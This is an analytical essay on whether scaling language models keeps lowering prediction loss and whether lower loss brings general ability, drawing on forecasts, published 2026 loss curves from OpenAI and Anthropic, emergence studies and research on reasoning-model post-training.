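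A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence. This figure is not directly comparable with the 17 percent from 2022, because general intelligence is much harder to achieve than useful language software. Both questions were about whether scale is enough, so a respondent could expect larger models to keep improving for years and still agree with the majority that it is not.

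### The largest models leave the universities

In the n-gram period, university researchers could still build models close in size to the largest, as they did with the Common Crawl model of 2014. Companies or company-backed laboratories later developed all the record-setting transformers from GPT-1 to PaLM. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

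Researchers were also moving to industry. According to the AI Index, the share of new North American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 44.4 percent in 2010 to 65.7 percent in 2019, while the share who stayed in academia fell from 42.1 to 23.7 percent. Most of this change came before GPT-2, and the figures cover all of AI, so large language models cannot have been the main cause. High salaries and the commercial success of deep learning in other areas are more likely explanations. The cost of training the largest models gave researchers who wanted to work on them another reason to leave academia.

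Universities continued to study language models. In *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) found 5,752 publications on the subject up to February 2023, with numbers rising steadily. Their search terms included BERT, which anyone could download and adapt. Research using language models therefore spread widely, while the training of the largest ones became concentrated in a few companies. One exception was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. An international group of more than a thousand researchers, organised by the company Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer.

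Participants in the workshop on GPT-3 had already proposed giving universities more computing resources, so that academics could help inform how companies used such models. They also suggested that the leading developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results, and should use that time to set norms for the field.

### Forecasting and research on AI risk

Cotra's report became a common starting point for people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to her announcement. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, called her approach the best available method for estimating when transformative AI would arrive. His opinion mattered because the foundation probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to Alexander's review, *Biological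 Anchors* (2022).

The effect on particular grants is harder to establish. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the results had already informed work on AI governance, but described its evidence as anecdotal. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* later argued that publicly conceding a 10 percent chance of general AI by 2036 did not excuse the foundation's position. That judgement was made in hindsight and does not show which decisions forecasting an earlier date would have changed.

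GPT-3's influence on forecasts is also easy to exaggerate. Cotra had started her report in May 2019, a year before GPT-3 came out, and she shortened her timeline in 2022 mainly because of a new view of what AI would have to do, not a new measurement of scaling. GPT-3 had a more direct effect on her research proposals. In March 2021 she urged safety researchers to practise on GPT-3 and similar models by trying to get useful advice from a model on subjects where it might have more information than the people supervising it. Before this, much work on controlling advanced AI had been theoretical or had used small systems in games.

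Later forecasters kept the idea of effective compute but replaced the comparison with the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's framework, used his own estimates of the compute required. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimates on the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a human expert. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses these measurements to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecast dates are slightly earlier than those in the previous update.

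Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the concept of time horizons, but her effective horizon length is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training, which nobody has measured directly for a complex skill. Researchers can measure METR's time horizon by giving tasks to people and to finished models.

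## Has prediction loss kept falling, and was scale the cause?

Two premises of the scaling argument are that loss keeps falling as models, data and compute grow, and that developers can obtain the compute and data they need. Published figures provide direct evidence about both, but they became scarce after GPT-3 because the leading companies mostly stopped disclosing how large their models were and how well the models predicted text.

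OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a partial exception. Soon after GPT-4 began training, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Because compute changed while the method did not, the result is good evidence that scale still lowered loss at GPT-4's size.

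### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published a longer series, which gives the losses of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

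The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models have gone below 0.8, and one reached about 0.76. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

The loss did not fall steadily. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, was an exception, with about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. The loss began falling steadily again with GPT-5.3, and it fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

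### METR's sevenfold acceleration

Cotra and Denain, at the evaluator METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The ratio is uncertain because the second line covers well under a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

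A straight line also describes the earlier years poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, depending on which 2022 date counts as GPT-3.5's release. But it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. A better description is a drop, a long and nearly flat stretch, and another drop.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^−0.178. If compute grows fivefold every year, this part is multiplied each year by

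5^−0.178 ≈ 0.75

Each year's improvement is therefore about three quarters of the previous year's. A loss 0.40 above the floor would fall by 0.10 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.056 in the third. If loss falls faster and faster, either effective compute is growing at an increasing rate, the formula no longer fits, or the measurements are misleading.

### Possible faults in the measurement

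The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. It adds that OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and that it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this.

If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.96 per token. That apparent increase of 0.05 would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of tokenizer could therefore make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not explain why loss fell so much in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

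Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so their loss might fall on code without falling as much on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 publicly downloadable models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov used only test material newer than the models' training data and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Models that predicted code well also tended to predict web text and other material well.

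That makes the choice of code less worrying, but a strong correlation across many developers' models doesn't rule out a change at one company. If OpenAI doubled the share of code in its training text in early 2026, its curve would bend even though the general pattern held. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

Two broad indices of test performance, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, had no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in December. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. They presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than METR's regular reports.

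### Two years of progress at once

A simpler reading is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's report for omitting it. In about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years.

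In the meantime, researchers would still have found better methods, and OpenAI would still have bought more chips. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could use the new methods and chips together. The timing is plausible, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, which leaves time for one or more increases in scale. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened.

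One can roughly check this reading by asking how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce each of METR's slopes. If loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178, the growth factor per year is

e^(s / (0.178 × x))

where s is the yearly fall in loss and x is the distance from the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table tries three values. It takes a typical loss of 0.92 for the earlier period and 0.84 for the later one.

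| Assumed floor | Growth per year before February 2026 | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 39-fold |

Epoch AI has estimated that the field's compute grows fivefold while its efficiency grows threefold, for a combined rate of 15-fold. The exponent comes from models trained on web text and may be different for code. Still, whatever floor is assumed, growth in the earlier period comes out far below the field's usual rate, while growth in the later period may have been ordinary. The flat stretch of OpenAI's curve may therefore be more unusual than the fall that followed.

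### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

According to Techkoll's summary of a comparison METR added to its analysis, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

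This supports gw's reading. If pretraining itself had hit a barrier between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. But Anthropic's less distinct acceleration could also mean that something helped both companies in 2026, such as better chips, better methods or AI that speeds up research.

The two curves can only be compared by shape, because the companies measured loss on different text and used different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard, but comparing the loss values would still require a shared test text.

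### Disappointing large runs

During OpenAI's flat stretch, many people claimed that scaling had stopped working. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, an early believer in scale who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

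OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed that summer and, according to Epoch AI, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations.

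The article's main explanation is a shortage of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. The run would probably have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, and OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. In You's words, this "would be pretty irresponsible". GPT-4 had taken about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, so multiplying its compute by 100 would have required some 800,000 newer ones for months. Few companies could have put enough chips for such a run in one place.

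Reinforcement learning also offered a cheaper way to improve models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. While such gains were available, a company under pressure to release a better model had little reason to wait a year for a larger pretraining run.

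The reports of late 2024 were right that a very large run had brought less than its developer wanted. GPT-4.5 was disappointing to use and expensive for what it offered. But OpenAI's figures show that it predicted text better than GPT-4, so any readers who concluded that larger models had stopped lowering the loss were wrong. By November 2026 Raschka could cite OpenAI's series as support for his view that pretraining had continued to improve while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

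The shortage did limit how fast models could grow. Multiplying compute by 100 every two years requires tenfold growth a year, which You considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires about fivefold growth a year, close to the actual rate since 2020. He expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. The premise that developers can obtain enough compute has held so far, but OpenAI could not keep up the pace of the early GPT models.

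### How much text is left

Sutskever gave a different reason for doubt in December 2024, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", he said, because computing power was growing but the supply of text was not. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said there was only one internet.

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. They revised this forecast two years later in *Will we run out of data?*, because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as edited sources such as books, and models could learn from the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. Villalobos and colleagues now estimated the usable stock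 of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a sense of what this means. A model that used 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

This is 27 times the size of the run that You did not expect until 2027. At fivefold growth a year, developers would need about two more years to reach this size. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need only about 58 trillion tokens. However, companies often train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends, to save on running costs. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ operations would use up the same stock.

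The first estimate was too pessimistic, since progress in pretraining had not stopped when 2026 began. The revised one has hardly been tested, because its range of dates has just begun. Sutskever gave no date, so a fall in loss two years later does not refute his prediction. Developers can also add text written by models, private documents and other kinds of data, but if they depend on these, they will have changed pretraining in much the way he predicted. Even if loss continued to fall, that change would weaken the premise that developers can simply obtain more of the same resources.

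### Separating compute from better methods

A falling loss can come from more compute, from better methods, or from both. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate them using more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023, mostly on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law like Chinchilla's and let each parameter and each training token become more effective over time:

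L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make parameters and tokens more effective. Under the formula, losses differ because of method when models from different years have the same N and D, and because of scale when models from the same year differ in N and D.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, compute becomes 2.8 times as effective each year, and later forecasters took their threefold figure from this estimate. The amount of compute grew even faster, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement over the period to that growth and the rest to better methods.

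The recent yearly rates, fivefold for compute and threefold for efficiency, give a similar split. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. Compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or about 59 percent, of the combined growth.

The data behind these results are noisy because research groups tuned their models with unequal care and tested them in slightly different ways. The formula also counts every gain that does not come from parameters or tokens as an improvement in method, including gains from cleaner training text.

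Direct experiments have explained only part of the estimated gain from better training methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the rest of the literature suggested less than another tenfold gain. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

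They explained most of the gap by training LSTMs and transformers at several scales. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its advantage was modest in small models but very large when they extrapolated to the largest runs. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Kaplan and colleagues had seen an early sign of this pattern in 2020, when LSTMs fell behind on the later tokens of a passage.

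The training of small models has also improved quickly in recent years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes a year later. Some of the speedup came from keeping the GPUs busier, which shortens training without reducing the amount of computation.

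If an invention's value depends on scale, progress cannot be divided neatly between compute and ideas. A transformer would have brought little benefit with the compute available in 2012, but by 2023 there was so much compute that an LSTM would have wasted most of it. Finding better methods also takes compute, because developers test many of them in smaller runs before committing to a large one.

The best evidence that scale lowers loss therefore comes from experiments that changed the scale and kept the method nearly constant, such as the eight GPT-3 models and the prediction of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI's new series doesn't isolate scale in this way, because OpenAI could have changed the compute, network design and training text all at once between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2. The series also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute.

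GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4 and had a lower loss. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, and the loss of GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4's. We would expect this if compute mattered a great deal and better methods had not yet made up for the reduction. But Brockman attributed the next model to two years of research, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used. To measure the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one model with GPT-4's compute and the methods of 2026, and another with GPT-4's methods and the compute of 2026. Without such runs, the fall in loss is consistent with scale being the main cause but does not establish it.

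## Does lower loss bring general ability, and does scale suffice?

Loss has fallen a long way since GPT-3, but people use language models for what they can do. The scaling argument holds only if lower loss also brings broad ability, and if developers can get there without an essential new idea. Some people at OpenAI thought loss and ability were very closely linked. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes a member of the model's team as saying that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". The evidence for this link is good among models trained in similar ways and much weaker otherwise.

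### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, while that of Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

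One of their examples is WiC, a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than chance. Like GPT-3, PaLM processes text only from left to right, so that limitation cannot fully explain GPT-3's failure.

Part of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

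| Probability per token | Loss per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

An increase from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11 to 60 percent, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.65 lowers the loss by more but barely changes the score.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, it improved smoothly with size. Wei and colleagues had earlier noticed that the loss on the correct answers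 was already falling in models whose scores had not yet improved.

A sum with one wrong digit is useless to a user, so the jump is real in practice. The dispute is about whether anyone could have predicted it. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the scoring rule seems to explain only part of the jump. If we treat every answer as three digits with equal and independent chances of being right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. That gives 0.13 to 0.21 for the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, where guessing would give 0.10, then 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit rises less abruptly than the original score, but the curve still steepens after 6.7 billion parameters.

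In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted ability against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same text, did about equally well on tests once they reached the same loss. On exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This happened even under a scoring rule that gave partial credit, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation can't fully account for it. In the same year, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public models from many developers and found that average test scores rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text.

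These are strong correlations, but loss does not determine accuracy even on the text used to measure it. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.6 nine times and 0.4 once. The second gives it 0.95 eight times and 0.4 twice. The first model picks the right token more often, but its loss is higher (0.55 against 0.22) because the second is much more confident when it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) works out this trade-off in general. It also proves, for one class of transformers, that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite having very low perplexity on it.

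### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models reach lower loss but do worse on some tasks, a pattern Ian McKenzie and colleagues called inverse scaling. In 2022 they offered prizes for examples, received 99 entries and gave awards to 11. One winning task asked models to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the famous ending. Another redefined a familiar symbol, such as π, and then asked a question about it.

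Wei and another group of colleagues soon ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose with model size on six tasks, and only four still got steadily worse.

Their explanation was that such a task contains an easier task as a distraction. For example, on multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted, a small model that picks between two options at random is right half the time. A medium-sized one that can answer the original questions but ignores the "not" is wrong nearly every time, and a still larger one that takes the "not" into account does well. Another such trend later reversed with GPT-4. In a task about whether a bet had been wise, earlier models had increasingly based their answers on whether the bet happened to pay off, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

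So most of the known cases of inverse scaling were temporary, at least on these tests. The contest still shows that a developer who sees loss falling cannot assume that every skill is improving. Some of the failures follow from the training objective, because the famous ending of a quotation is the more likely continuation of most texts that begin that way.

### The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

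In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. In one, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Another was about where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, and GPT-2's answer was "my mom's house". Scott Alexander tried these prompts on a later version of GPT-3 in 2022, and its answers were seven frogs and the dry cleaner's.

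By then Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had a new list of failures for GPT-3. In their best-known example, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They selected the published failures from 157 prompts. GPT-3 handled roughly half of the 157 correctly, which still made it unreliable.

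Single prompts are weak evidence either way, because a different wording can change the answer and later models may have been trained on the published lists. Standard tests are stronger evidence. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score on the harder school science questions rose from 51.5 to 96.3 percent, and the score on questions about numbers in a passage rose from 36.5 to 80.9. According to Epoch AI, top scores on most of the tests where GPT-3 had a meaningful score were close to the maximum before GPT-5 came out.

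Leaked test questions may have inflated some of these results. To test this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in 2024 in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models did about equally well on both.

People who expected the specific failures of 2020 to persist were therefore wrong about nearly all of them. It is less clear that scale fixed them, because the version of GPT-3 that Alexander tested was no larger than the original, and OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions.

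### Loss levels and the abilities OpenAI pairs with them

OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026 came with an account of what models could do at each level of loss. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) summarises it roughly as follows.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
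| below 0.8 | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for a long time |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

OpenAI places the start of groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra. An internal model from November has already reached 0.732.

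The pairing answers in hindsight Gwern's 2020 question about which abilities a given reduction in loss would bring. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear where on the scale. Even the forecast for the next level doesn't include a specific ability, so almost any striking new result could seem to confirm it.

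The table also cannot show that lower loss caused the abilities. While OpenAI's losses fell, its researchers also improved reinforcement learning, gave models tools and let them write much longer answers. Anything that improved between 2022 and 2026 would correlate with the abilities about as well, and we cannot separate these influences with data from one company and only a few levels.

GPT-4 reached a loss of 0.91 in 2023, but OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared only in September 2024, with almost the same loss. Even if effective reasoning required a loss of about 0.91, reaching it was evidently not enough. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not correspond directly to practical tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's performance without lowering its loss.

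### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

OpenAI itself gave the first large demonstration that a model could gain ability without lower loss. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might answer a request with a list of similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues trained it further in three stages to do what users wanted. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

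Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The extra training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

This does not mean that the small model knew as much as GPT-3. Raters judged how well each answer met a request, and most requests came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted things like drafts, summaries and suggestions. The new training made the models slightly worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, until Ouyang and colleagues added back some of the original training in text prediction. InstructGPT was better at using what it had learned, and for many users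 that mattered more than GPT-3's hundredfold advantage in size.

### Reasoning models and the case of GPT-4o and o3

To train a reasoning model, the developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises, and lets it write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and the reasoning model o1 solved 74 percent.

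Anthropic used OpenAI's models to argue that loss does not reflect such gains. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post in which Kaplan made this argument. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Losses can be compared only within one company.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
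| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would restrict GPT-4.5 but allow the more capable o3.

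Lower loss does help in the same table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.028 lower, scores 10 points higher. At that rate, the small difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points. This is a rough estimate from two models that also differ in other ways, but the remaining gap is too large for the imprecision to matter much.

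Loss cannot show the effects of this kind of training, for two reasons. First, OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Second, loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text, so the model cannot write out intermediate steps before each prediction. Similarly, a person might struggle to give the product of 37 and 48 immediately but work it out correctly on paper.

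OpenAI's models became much more capable from 2023 to 2025, while their scale stayed roughly flat. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could, measured by the time a person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the factor was 36. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

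### How much of the recent progress shows up in the loss

Ivanov also used the 19 downloadable models to separate the two sources of progress. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress happened without any fall in loss, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

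The other half presumably came with better prediction, which substantially supports the link between loss and ability. Ivanov is unsure whether the split holds for the leading companies' unreleased or closed models. The formula also attributes everything that changed over time to the release date, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In December 2026, METR hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. This would explain why the trend in the ability indices did not bend when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. The indices let a model write as much as it needs, so its score depends on this skill as well as on prediction. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers also say that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

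On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models could have improved mostly at using long outputs up to 2025 and mostly at prediction in 2026. An ability index could then rise at a steady rate throughout, even though the loss stayed flat and then fell steeply. One could test this by scoring all the models again with the same short limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should then follow the loss more closely.

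### Did post-training draw the ability out or add it?

Reasoning models can be read as a success for scale or as evidence against it. Pachocki sees them as a success, because he thinks methods such as reinforcement learning are mostly "*harnessing*" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of text. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

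There is good evidence for this. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a range of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its average scores on the multiple-choice questions were 73.7 and 74.0 percent. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that PaLM could already reason better than anyone had realised. When the examples in the prompt included written-out steps, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 18 to 57 percent without further training. This method did little for models below about 100 billion parameters, so the ability it brought out seems to depend on size.

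Yang Yue and colleagues tested the idea on reasoning models in 2025. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each model many tries at every problem. The trained versions did much better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models solved at least as many problems, and often more. A model that solves a problem on only 2 percent of its tries has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries. On this account, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce good solutions that were already possible but rare.

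But a model can also be right by luck. Answers on the olympiad qualifying exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning, which partly answers the objection. Still, an ability that appears once in several hundred tries is of little use to anyone who doesn't already know the answer, and dependability is a large part of what people mean by ability.

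Longer training may also teach a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The two results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing skills and long training builds new ones. Nobody has shown when training shifts from one to the other in the largest models.

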